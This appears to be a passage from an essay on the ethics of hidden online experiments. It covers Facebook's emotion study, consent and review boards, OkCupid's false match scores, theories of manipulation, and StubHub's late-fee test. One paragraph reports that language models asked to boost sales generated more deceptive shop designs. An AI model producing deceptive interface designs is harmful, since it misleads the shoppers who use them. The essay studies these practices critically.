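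People may also disapprove of an experiment and choose it anyway. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When asked what was morally best, 39% picked a randomised test over either of two ways of promoting the programme. The researchers then told 500 other people that their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, and 72% chose the test. Of 75 policymakers and welfare staff, 67% did the same. Participants in the real decision had some chance of earning money later by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information, but raising that chance from 10% to 90% made no significant difference. They were also choosing for other people, so their position differs from that of a user who discovers that a platform has tested something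 on them.

Together, these studies suggest that a sizeable minority of people really do dislike some experiments more than any of the options being tested, and that the size of this minority depends heavily on the subject and the wording. The aversion is most consistent for experiments involving hospitals and drugs. For companies, the best evidence, from Mislavsky's team, suggests that people mainly care about how a test affects its participants.

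### What users say about being told

Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit about academic research on social media. Respondents rated nine features of a study by how much each affected their concern. The largest share, 38.3%, gave the top rating, "extremely important", to whether the people in the study knew about it. The type of data got that rating from 21.2% and the length of data collection from 11.2%.

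*Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub's letter to Nature, summarised the survey result as nearly 40% of users valuing transparency most. This slightly overstates the result, because participants rated each feature separately and someone who called awareness extremely important could have said the same of several others. The survey asked about academics, and people may hold companies to a different standard.

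The same participants judged four published experiments, including some in which researchers had sent users private messages or replied publicly to their posts. On average, participants found the experiments somewhat acceptable. This fits the results of Mislavsky's team better than it first appears to. People who are asked what matters in general say they want to know about studies, but they don't necessarily condemn a particular harmless study for being undisclosed.

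### May the company impose either version?

Meyer and Chabris assume that the chief executive may send either letter to everyone. This is easy to accept for letters, but on a platform it is often in dispute. Simonsohn told Esade that Facebook did wrong in the emotion study by filling people's feeds with sad posts, and that users would have objected even more if it had done so to everybody. If he is right, most of Facebook's critics objected to one of the versions rather than to the experiment, and to answer them Meyer has to show that this version was acceptable in itself. She told the American Marketing Association that the limits of A/B testing are much like those of business ethics in general, where advertising is fine and false advertising is not. That seems right, but then the argument can't settle whether any particular version is acceptable.

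Some tests include a version that the company would never release. When Microsoft deliberately slowed Bing down for some users, it had no plan to make Bing slower for everyone. A defender of that test can still point to the low risk and to what Microsoft learned, but can't say that users would have received the slow version anyway.

The premise that nobody knows which version is better is also open to question. The chief executive has a hunch about the letters, but that is weak evidence, since most of the ideas that companies test fail. The more serious problem is that the argument requires uncertainty about what is good for users, and a company may be uncertain only about profit. In the Caesars slot machine test, nobody knew whether players would notice the higher rate, but anyone could have known which machines were worse for them. The argument also fails if the company already has good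 reason to think one version safer.

Whether testing exposes fewer people depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have released the change to everyone, a test on half of its users halves the exposure. But easy testing also encourages companies to try ideas that they would never have released without a test. Suppose a company used to release one new idea a month to all its users, and now tests twenty a month, each on a random 10%. The average user encounters two untested ideas a month instead of one. Because most of these tests end within weeks and the company drops the failures, users may still be better off, even though the company experiments on them more.

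### Comparing without concealing

If all the premises hold, the test is no worse than the overnight change. A critic can accept this and still conclude that companies should tell users about both. Meyer and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they agree that people can often reasonably insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them.

A test can also be harder to notice than a change for everyone. If a social network gives all its users a new opening screen, they can compare it with the old one and complain about it together. If it gives the screen to a random half, those users may not realise that others still have the old one, or that the company hasn't decided whether to keep the new one. The difference is smaller for ranking algorithms, because users can rarely see changes to them, even changes that apply to everyone.

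The argument supports little secrecy, as the letters to employees show. The chief executive has to keep quiet about them only until she has the results. She can then tell everyone there were two letters, why she sent them and which one worked. Meyer has said that the researchers behind the emotion study should have debriefed the people in it. She and Chabris hope that managers will have less reason to fear debriefing once people stop seeing experiments as sinister.

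Simonsohn disagrees with Meyer about whether people dislike experiments, but he too thinks that companies should be open about them. In the Esade interview, he tells companies "don't be afraid to let your users know", as long as they test nothing that people would reject outside an experiment. A Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of Meyer's 2019 talk suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking, "Would you be willing to help us find out?" A platform couldn't ask this before every test, but it could admit in a general notice that it often doesn't know which version is better and tries both.

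## The view that users must consent

Some critics think a general notice about testing is not enough, because it does not ask users for consent. They think a company that experiments on people should explain the study beforehand and let them refuse, as university researchers normally do. Their main example is Facebook's emotion study, a psychology experiment on people who had not knowingly agreed to take part.

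### The Facebook emotion study

Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. Their paper, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), describes how, from 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook filtered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English.

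Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. Facebook then ran two experiments at the same time. In one, the treatment group saw fewer positive posts from friends, and in the other, the treatment group saw fewer negative posts. Each time these users loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's account number. They could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages, and the filter did not affect private messages.

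Removing posts changes a feed even if the posts have nothing to do with emotion, so each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. For example, 46.8% of all posts were positive, so if a user in the treatment group lost 10% of positive posts, the matching control feed lost 4.68% of all posts.

The researchers measured the share of positive and negative words in users' own posts that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once, and together they wrote 122 million words. The table shows how each treatment group differed from its control group, in percentage points of all words written.

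| Change to the feed | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. Positive words made up roughly 4 to 5% of what people wrote, so this is a relative fall of 2 to 3%. The filter had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Kramer and his co-authors describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and the drop in writing was probably the more useful result for that purpose.

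The word counts are weaker evidence about how people felt. "I am not happy" contains a positive word, and someone whose friends seem subdued may hold back a cheerful post without feeling any worse. The psychologist John Grohol, quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, thought the researchers had trusted their software too much and had not discussed its limits. The averages also can't show whether everyone changed slightly or a few people changed a lot. The average would be the same if everyone wrote one fewer positive word per thousand or if one person in twenty wrote 20 fewer.

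### Who reviewed it

Universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that check research on people before it starts. Cornell's board decided it did not need to review this study because Facebook had conducted it independently. The law professor James Grimmelmann collected the accounts in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). Cornell stated that Hancock and Guillory had only taken part in initial discussions, analysed results and helped write the study's paper. In that paper, however, all three authors take credit for designing the research, and Kramer alone for analysing the data.

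Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), asked about ethics. She said the authors told her that Cornell's board had approved the study, on the grounds that Facebook filters feeds all the time. The journal relied on that approval, but Cornell later said the board had decided that no review was necessary.

In July 2014 the editor-in-chief of PNAS, Verma, published an expression of concern. He wrote that Facebook's collection of the data might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, but Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so, and that the rule did not bar the authors from using the data. He stood by the decision to publish.

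Kramer defended the study in a public post. According to IT Pro's *Facebook's mood-changing news feed tests prompt apology from researchers*, he wrote that Facebook had wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out, and was also concerned that gloomy posts might lead people to avoid the site. Studying the first concern could help users, but the second is at least partly about keeping them on the site. In an extract published by FutureFive Australia, Kramer called the effect the smallest the researchers could statistically detect, and said they had never meant to upset anyone. He apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions*, quotes his admission that the benefits may not have justified that anxiety.

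The paper gives the small effects more weight than Kramer's post does. It argues that at Facebook's scale even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, and that the findings matter for public health. It is hard to argue both that the effect was important enough to publish for these reasons and that it was too small for anyone to mind.

### What the Common Rule covers

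The Common Rule covers research on people if a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates it, according to the Social Security Administration's version of the text. Tests that a company pays for itself usually fall outside the rule, however risky they are.

Many tests would fall outside the Common Rule even if they were federally funded. According to Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, the rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Most A/B tests are meant to settle one company's decision about one product. A team testing a new opening screen wants to know whether it brings people back to the app, and may not care whether it would work anywhere else. The emotion study sought a general conclusion, so it fits the definition and fell outside the rule only because of who ran it.

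Researchers who are covered must normally explain the study's purpose, what will happen, the foreseeable risks and whom to contact, and say that taking part is voluntary. But a review board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impractical without the waiver. A board might have waived it for the emotion study, since telling people that their friends' happy posts were missing would have spoiled the result. Nobody would then have consented, but someone independent of the researchers would have considered the risks first and could have required a debriefing.

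Universities often apply the rule more widely than the law requires. Meyer (2020), in *There Oughta Be a Law*, cites an estimate that 74% to 90% of institutions had historically promised to follow it for all their research on people, regardless of who funded it. In 2011 US officials proposed making this compulsory for domestic institutions that receive some federal money for such research. They narrowed the proposal to clinical trials in 2015 and dropped it in 2017. Even the 2011 version would not have covered companies without federal funding.

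### Avoiding review by working with a company

Cornell had promised to apply the Common Rule to all its research on people. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) argues that collaborations like this one let academics escape such promises. He calls it "IRB laundering" when a university that has to follow the rules avoids both review and informed consent by leaving enough of the work to a company that doesn't.

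Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, then both law professors at the University of Maryland, made the charge in a 2014 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They argued that people who design a study are engaged in it even if someone else carries it out. By Cornell's reasoning, they wrote, the Stanford Prison Experiment, a notorious study in which students played guards and prisoners, would have been acceptable if Facebook had "conducted independently" the experiment at its headquarters.

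Meyer disagreed about the law. According to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, she accepted that federal policy did not require Cornell's board to review the study. She and Grimmelmann could both be right, since Cornell may have followed a policy that has the gap he describes. "Laundering" also suggests an intention to avoid review, which the public statements don't show. The researchers had an obvious reason to work with Facebook, because no university could have changed the feeds itself.

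### From respect to consent

The moral case for consent applies no matter who funds a study. A US national commission set it out in the *Belmont Report* (1979), whose principles underlie the Common Rule. The commission held that researchers must respect people's autonomy, and that withholding information someone needs for a considered judgment shows a lack of respect unless there is a compelling reason to do so.

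An experiment enlists people in somebody else's project. A person using Facebook that January was helping psychologists answer a question. She might have been glad to help, or she might have thought it cruel to hide good news from people who might be having a bad week. Since nobody told her about the study, she couldn't act on either opinion. To respect her, the researchers had to tell her and let her decline. Failing to do so was wrong even if the study didn't harm her, just as it is wrong for a neighbour to borrow a car without asking even if he returns it undamaged.

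Meyer replies, as part of her argument about the A/B illusion, that Facebook could have changed everyone's feed without asking. Defenders of consent can answer with the Belmont Report's distinction between practice and research. A doctor who gives an accepted treatment is engaged in practice, which aims solely at the patient's well-being, but an activity with any element of research should go through review. Similarly, a platform may have different aims when it makes a change and when it tests that change, even if both look the same to a user.

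The distinction fits medicine better than platforms. A social network that rearranges its feed to sell more advertisements is not acting solely for its users' well-being, whether or not it runs a test. If medical practice is exempt from the stricter rules only because doctors act solely for their patients' well-being, the network's ordinary changes are not exempt. By this reasoning, many changes that involve no experiment would also require consent. The critics of the emotion study did not ask for that, so they need another reason to treat tests differently. The best available reason is that users are usually less likely to notice a test than a change made for everyone, and so have less chance to decide whether to stay.

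### Why accepting the terms is not enough

The emotion paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Grimmelmann and Henry replied that the policy in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". A later version listed research among the company's "internal operations", which they thought poorly described an article in a scientific journal. Both versions covered how Facebook used information about people, but neither mentioned changing what people saw to study their reactions.

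Better wording would have solved only part of the problem. Informed consent requires a description of the particular study and its risks, but people may accept a site's terms years before the study is planned. They must also be able to refuse the study without giving up the whole service, including contact with friends who use it, and rejecting the terms doesn't give them that choice. Facebook also acknowledged that its study might have included minors, whose parents would normally have to agree.

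In *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Klugman concludes that companies could have voluntarily adopted the standards of research ethics but have chosen not to, which leaves it to users to quit or governments to regulate. Accepting the terms still has some value, because it lets users know, at least in principle, that the company collects data and changes its service. But that acceptance is permission for the service in general, which is too broad to count as consent to a psychology experiment.

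### OkCupid and tests that mislead

A few weeks after the outcry over Facebook, OkCupid's co-founder Rudder (2014) published *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, in which he described three experiments that the dating site had run. He told readers that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any time.

On 15 January 2013, OkCupid removed all profile pictures for seven hours. When the pictures came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had begun while the pictures were hidden, and many of those conversations ended. OkCupid had removed the pictures for everyone and compared the day with a normal Tuesday, so this was not an A/B test. In another experiment, it hid the text of some profiles half the time and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of how people rated one another.

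In the third experiment, OkCupid told pairs of people whom its algorithm rated a 30% match that they were a 90% match. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange at least four messages, the site's measure of a real conversation. OkCupid also told some good matches that they were bad. It gave users the correct figures after the experiment, whereas Facebook had made no similar disclosure after its study. In a comment under the post, a reader named Brandon wrote "You're just lying to people" about the third experiment, though he accepted the first two as A/B testing.

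In *The ethics of online research with unsuspecting users*, Benbunan-Fich (2017) reserves "A/B testing" for comparisons of two versions of an interface and proposes the term "C/D experimentation" for changes to an algorithm that intentionally misinform or mislead users. She recommends a code of conduct shared by online companies, special provisions for C/D experiments on social networks, and an independent board to defend users.

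It makes sense to treat deception separately because it undermines what consent protects. OkCupid users deciding whether to write to a stranger relied on a number that the company knew to be false. But Benbunan-Fich ties deception to changes beneath the surface, and each often occurs without the other. A new ranking algorithm need not mislead anyone, and a shop can deceive customers by changing only the interface, for example by adding a false countdown clock. The emotion study is a borderline case because Facebook told users nothing false but took advantage of some users' belief that the feed showed everything their friends posted.

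People can consent to being misled. The revised Common Rule has a category called authorized deception, in which, as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College explains it, participants agree in advance to a study knowing that they may be unaware of its purpose or misled about it. OkCupid could have asked for volunteers willing to see a few false percentages and get the true ones later. But those volunteers might have trusted the percentages less, so the experiment would have measured a weaker effect than the one OkCupid wanted to know about.

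### Four principles from medicine

Polonioli, Floridi and colleagues apply four principles from medical ethics to A/B testing: respect people's autonomy, treat them fairly, avoid harming them, and do them some good. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed these principles.

In their discussion of autonomy, Polonioli and colleagues consider informed consent a priority for "back-end" tests, which change algorithms rather than layouts, because users can't detect them. They worry most about tests that give the algorithm a new goal. Adjusting a feed already designed to get likes may make its effects slightly better or worse, but a feed designed to keep people on the platform for years could affect them in ways nobody has seen before.

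To judge fairness, they borrow the medical idea of equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which option is better for the people in a trial. They loosen this standard for platforms, because companies often have a hunch about which version is better, but still object when there is clear evidence that one version would serve users better. They also want companies to check whether a change that helps on average hurts a particular group. To avoid harm, companies should screen vulnerable people out of experiments. The duty to do good is weaker and requires companies only to consider users' welfare as well as profit.

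The screening proposal could backfire if a network leaves teenagers out of its tests and then releases the winning version to everyone, because nobody will have tested that version on teenagers. The four principles are also not ranked. Polonioli and colleagues regard this as an advantage because people can weigh the principles differently in different cases, and they offer 15 questions to help. But a company that has to choose between asking permission and getting a reliable result can answer all 15 and still choose whichever it prefers.

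### Which tests would need consent

Few people think a platform needs consent to test a button colour. Grimmelmann and Henry asked for a clear line between routine product tests with minimal risk and research that needs ethical review. They put in the second category research involving psychological manipulation, deception, vulnerable groups, risks of significant harm or discomfort, or civic matters such as voting, as well as anything designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

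This last criterion has odd results. Kohavi and his colleagues repeated the test of rounded buttons on three commercial websites to learn something general, so their study would have needed review even though rounded corners endanger nobody. A company that ran the same test and kept the result to itself would not need review, so the rule would give companies one more reason not to publish.

The argument from respect, that people must consent whenever someone uses them to learn something, also implausibly requires consent to tests of button colours. A more limited principle would require consent only when a test involves something people would reasonably want a say in. Grimmelmann and Henry suggest such a standard when they argue that hiding research can be deceptive if a reasonable consumer would care about it when choosing a service. They cite a survey in which 57% of people who had heard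 of the emotion study said they would not have wanted someone they cared about to be in it. Most of them had presumably heard about it from hostile news coverage, but a similar result seems very unlikely for a test of button colours.

The psychologist Yarkoni, in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, thinks the emotion study belongs with the routine tests. He argues that it added no risk beyond that of using Facebook, and that large companies run thousands of similar experiments every day. Grimmelmann and Henry also believe that such experiments are common. In one of their examples, Facebook let users post 75 million links that their friends never saw. They reasonably draw the opposite conclusion, since being widespread doesn't make a practice acceptable. Yarkoni's argument about risk is stronger, but it addresses the objection that the study harmed users, not the objection that it failed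 to respect them.

Another objection is that people would ignore constant requests. Some writers compare consent to accepting a cookie notice with a single click. The comparison weakens the case for requiring consent, because people click these notices away unread, and consent given that way would be no better informed than acceptance of the terms. Fewer requests would help. Someone in ten two-week tests at a time would get about 260 requests a year, but only two or three if one test in a hundred required consent.

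Companies also worry that refusals would bias their results, since people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose a company asks everyone first and randomly assigns the 60% who agree, and a new feed raises next-day return by 0.4 points among them but would lower it by 0.1 points among the rest. The test would show a gain of 0.4 points, while the gain across all users would be 0.2. This is a real drawback, and medical researchers accept a similar one whenever they run a trial on volunteers. Accepting it is easier to justify for an experiment on people's moods than for one on menu layout.

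### Opt-outs, thresholds and boards

One compromise is a standing opt-out, a setting that removes a user from all but the most routine tests. It is easy to provide and interrupts nobody. But most people never change their settings, and someone who doesn't know the setting exists hasn't agreed to anything. A company would respect people more by asking each user once, separately from the terms of service, and giving the full service to those who decline. Users would be consenting to studies that haven't been designed yet, so their consent would be less informed than consent to a particular study, though a yearly reminder and a list of finished tests would partly make up for this. Neither arrangement shields users from experimental changes for long, because those who stay out of a test still get whatever the company releases afterwards.

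Another compromise requires consent only above a certain level of risk. Polonioli and colleagues would require consent for something like the emotion study but not for a new layout. They also suggest making companies compensate people in risky tests, perhaps with premium features, which would force companies to tell those people about the tests.

A consent threshold based on risk is hard to apply because companies often run tests precisely because they don't know the risks, as Facebook did with the emotion study. It also depends on the baseline used to measure risk. According to Fiske, Cornell's board reasoned that Facebook filters feeds all the time, so the experiment resembled users' everyday experience. By that standard, the more a company already manipulates its users, the less risk each new experiment adds. A threshold based on subject matter, such as moods, elections or children, is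 cruder but harder to get around, because a company can't weaken it by changing its ordinary product.

Someone still has to apply the threshold. Grimmelmann and Henry want a board of experts in ethics, law, privacy and security, along with user representatives. Its members could reject a project without being penalized, management couldn't overrule them, and outside auditors would see the records. This board would be far more independent than the five-employee group Facebook described in 2016. Polonioli's team worry about speed, and cite a finding that only 6% of review boards had adequate tools for judging internet research. They propose a board with both internal and external members. The internal members could approve a test alone if they all agreed and the external members took too long or did not cooperate. This exception would need a strict definition of "too long", or the company could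 use it for tests that the external members were slow to accept.

A board can judge risks that users would find hard to assess, but it can't decide on a user's behalf that she is willing to take part. If the reason for seeking consent is respect for persons, board review is best seen as a condition for waiving consent in particular cases, as under the Common Rule. The board that Benbunan-Fich proposes would also hear complaints from users, who can only complain about an experiment if someone tells them, at least afterwards, that they were in it.

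## The view that hidden testing enables manipulation

Some critics worry more about what a company learns from a test than about the test itself. A week-long test may not harm the people in it, but the company can use the result to influence millions of people for years. If the winning version works by bypassing their judgement, the test has helped the company to manipulate them. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the term is defined, and philosophers disagree about that, especially about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

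### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they are open. Someone who persuades you offers reasons that you can examine, and if someone robs you at gunpoint, you know why you are handing over your wallet. Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation, since a liar steers people by giving them a false belief. Manipulators can also exploit guilt, desire, or a common bias such as the tendency to do what others are doing.

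By this definition, some nudges are manipulative. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose in order to influence their choice. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label does not manipulate anyone, because it is in plain view and helps people think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, because it relies on a bias they don't notice. The placement may still be justified, since Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm but that a greater benefit can outweigh it.

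Manipulation harms people's autonomy. Autonomous people can think through their choices and act on them, and they would endorse their motives as their own if they reflected on them. Manipulation can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen or make them act for reasons that aren't really theirs. Susser and colleagues imagine a well-meaning manipulator who secretly gets a man to eat better and exercise. The man becomes healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does.

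Their main example is targeted advertising, in which a company uses data about people to decide what to show them and when. They argue that digital technology suits manipulation because companies can see people's weaknesses in the data, change what the screen shows in response, and rely on people to stop noticing an app once they are used to it. An A/B test, by contrast, needs no data about anyone's personality. Because it compares group averages, the weaknesses it finds are mostly ones that many people share.

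### How tests find weaknesses that nobody is looking for

Designers use the terms "dark patterns" and "deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit users' weaknesses to get them to act against their own interests. One example is a free trial that turns into a paid subscription unless the user remembers to cancel. An interview published by the AI institute Stanford HAI describes shops that show made-up counts of people viewing an item, and countdown timers that restart whenever the page reloads.

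A company can arrive at such designs without setting out to trick anyone. Deceptive Design's *The rise of deceptive patterns* gives the example of a test in which online shoppers see either a notice that 20 other people are looking at the item or a notice that only two are left. The software reports whether either version sold significantly more, but it doesn't record why or check whether the notices are true. The winning notice may have given shoppers useful information, or it may have rushed them. The team releases the winner and develops its next ideas with that success in mind.

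Exploitative designs can become more common over many rounds of testing even if nobody on the team prefers them. Suppose 10 of every 100 ideas work by exploiting a weakness, and 60% of these raise sales, compared with a third of the other ideas. The company keeps the ideas that raise sales, 6 of the 10 and 30 of the 90, so exploitative designs make up 17% of what it releases. If the next 100 ideas resemble the ones that succeeded, the share rises to 26% after the second round and 39% after the third. Each round multiplies the ratio of exploitative to other designs by 0.6 ÷ 0.333, or 1.8.

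The calculation depends on exploitative designs doing better on the chosen metric. This is plausible for sales in a two-week test but less so for sales over a year, because shoppers who feel tricked may return the goods or go elsewhere. A company could also reject misleading versions before testing them, whatever they might earn. The legal scholar Willis argues in *Deception by Design* that digital design will produce deception unless the law restrains it. That claim is too strong if applied to every company, but a team that looks only at short-term sales has nothing to stop its designs from becoming deceptive.

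A similar pressure affects pages written by AI. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined about a thousand online shop components generated by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Instructions that stressed business interests, such as increasing sales, led to significantly more deceptive designs. Stressing values in the instructions was the most effective way to reduce them. A company that lets a model write the versions for its tests could therefore test deceptive pages without having asked for them.

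Secret testing makes it harder for users to protect themselves. Shoppers who learned that a notice had outperformed 19 other wordings would have some reason to distrust it. If they could see the rejected versions, they might also notice what the chosen one leaves out.

### Hidden fees at StubHub

A test by the ticket resale website StubHub shows how much a company can gain from a design that makes prices harder to judge. In 2015, StubHub was showing visitors the full price, including fees, as soon as they opened an event's page. From 19 to 31 August, it showed a random half of its US visitors only the seller's price at first, then added its fee of about 15% at checkout. Several million people took part, according to *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020).

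Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more on average than those who saw it from the start. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, partly because they chose better seats. The two effects add up to about 19.5%, so at least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive tickets (5.4 ÷ 19.5).

The fee put many people off once they saw it. In the group shown the fee late, only 18.5% of those who reached the final step completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% in the other group. But so many more people in the first group reached that step that total purchases still rose.

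Blake and colleagues explain the result with the example of a buyer who would normally choose a ticket costing $100 in total. If the fee is hidden, she picks one listed at $100 and then faces a bill of $115. To stay within $100, she would have to go back and find a ticket listed at about $87. Fewer than a quarter of the users shown the fee late went back to look for something cheaper. Some may have been reluctant to give up a seat they had already chosen, and others may have found it too much trouble to start again and work out the fee for each new ticket.

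Experience with the site protected people only a little. The table shows how much revealing fees late raised spending and the likelihood of buying, grouped by how often people had visited the site before the test.

| Earlier visits | Share of users | Rise in revenue per user | Rise in likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 67% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 27% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
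| 10 or more | 6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |

Frequent visitors may also differ from others in ways such as income, so the table can't show exactly how much they had learned. But after StubHub switched the whole site to late fees, buyers who had already encountered them during the test spent about as much over the next three months as buyers who were new to them. A few days' experience had apparently not helped buyers anticipate the full price.

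StubHub already had reason to suspect this weakness. It had shown fees late until the start of 2014, and in a 2012 test it had shown them upfront for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, though the estimate was uncertain because there were so few matches. The case is therefore better evidence that a test can measure a weakness precisely than that it can find one nobody suspected.

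In StubHub's test, buyers who saw fees only late in the purchase were 3.3% less likely to stop using the site afterwards. Blake and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because people who buy also learn whether the site is fast and reliable. Still, a team that used repeat purchases to check for harm would have found none. Nine years later, according to Deceptive Design, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over hidden fees and other design tactics, including countdown timers.

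Whether the late fees count as manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition is debatable. Every buyer saw the full price before paying, so StubHub did not hide the fee itself. But buyers couldn't easily see how the delay had affected them, because they didn't know which ticket, if any, they would have chosen if they had seen the full price from the start. That influence seems hidden enough to count, but someone who thinks openness requires only a visible price would disagree.

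### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see what he is doing. In another example, a woman who works in online marketing starts seeing ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

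Klenk also objects that if influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, whether manipulation happens depends on the victim. A car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would be manipulating her if she didn't notice, but not if she did. Victims would then be partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and Klenk fears that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

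Susser and colleagues distinguish trying to manipulate someone from succeeding, so they can blame the salesman for the attempt even if the customer sees through it. The baby advertisements are harder for them, because the woman sees through the attempt and it works anyway. They could reply that she knows why the advertisements appear but not how they are changing her mind. But we rarely know how something changes our feelings, so by that standard almost every influence on them would be hidden.

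According to Klenk, a person manipulates someone by trying to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for it. He gives the example of an app that sends notifications. The designers are manipulating users if they would have chosen a message that raised engagement even if it gave users no reason to open the app, but not if they chose it because it gave them such a reason. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because manipulators can plan very carefully.

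This account fits A/B testing closely, because a team that releases whichever version sells most, without asking why, is indifferent in this sense. But it covers far too many cases to identify which tests are wrong. Suppose a ticket site tests larger photographs of the view from each seat, which help people to choose. If the team would have released any picture that raised sales, then on this account it is manipulating its customers with accurate photographs. Klenk accepts that many economic dealings count as manipulative on his account, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That reply is consistent, but critics of testing still need another way to distinguish the photographs from the late fees.

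In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a collection they edited, Jongepier and Klenk discuss Robert Noggle's alternative view that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A false belief falls short because beliefs should be true. By this test, accurate photographs are not manipulative, but showing fees late in the purchase is manipulative if StubHub meant people to underestimate the price. Emotional blackmail is a problem for this view because giving in to someone who threatens to make your life miserable may be reasonable.

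In the same collection, W. Jared Parmer says he thinks gamification, the use of points, levels and other game features to motivate people, becomes manipulative when it involves deceiving people about the designers' purposes. For instance, if a language app awards points for daily lessons, users may assume that the points are meant to help them learn. If the company chose the points system because it made people watch more advertisements, and led users to think otherwise, Parmer would call it manipulative even though users can see the points.

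Noggle's view handles the ticket examples best, because it makes manipulation depend on whether the company wants people to make a mistake. But the dispute matters less for A/B tests than it seems. Jongepier and Klenk point out that even philosophers who think manipulation can be open should accept that it is easier when people don't know about it. Hiding an influence can therefore make things worse even if the hiding isn't what makes the influence manipulative.

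### Concealed tests and concealed influences

A company can conceal that it is running a test without concealing how a particular version influences people, and vice versa, though critics often treat the two as the same thing.

Suppose a shop secretly tests a countdown timer that restarts whenever the page reloads. Shoppers do not know that they are in a test or that the deadline is false. Critics usually have this kind of case in mind, and it is manipulative on any of these accounts if the shop wants the false deadline to rush people.

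Now suppose the shop secretly tests 10% off against free delivery and states the terms of each offer clearly. Shoppers don't know that others have a different offer, but they can see what theirs is worth and decide whether they want it. The concealment doesn't bypass their judgement about whether to buy, though it may still wrong them for other reasons, such as the lack of consent or unfairness to those with the worse offer.

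A shop could also announce the test and still hide the influence. It might post the notice "We are trying out two versions of our checkout" while showing half the shoppers the false timer. Those shoppers know about the test, but the notice gives them no reason to doubt the deadline. If the timer wins and the shop releases it to everyone, it is just as false as after a secret test.

Finally, both the test and the influence can be open. A savings app might tell its users that it is comparing monthly messages with and without a chart of the interest they have earned, to find out which leads people to save more. Users can also judge the chart for themselves. Klenk's example of the father and daughter shows that this openness may not be enough. If the app openly tested messages designed to make people feel guilty about their spending, Klenk would still call them manipulative, while Susser and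 colleagues would not, as long as users could see how the messages worked on them.

So whether a company discloses a test does not determine whether the winning version is manipulative. How much disclosure helps depends on what the company discloses. Telling StubHub's visitors that they were in the late-fee group would have helped only if they understood what that meant. Telling them that the company was trying to raise revenue would have made them a little more careful. The most useful disclosure would have been that people spend about 21% more when they see the fee late, because visitors can't observe that effect in themselves. Even that might not have fully protected them, given how much late fees raised spending among frequent users.

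A notice that appeared only during StubHub's test would have missed most of the people affected. The test lasted less than two weeks and showed fees late in the purchase to only half of US visitors, but the company then did this to everyone. Seeing the full price from the start would have been better for the people the notice missed, and StubHub could have shown it without mentioning the test.

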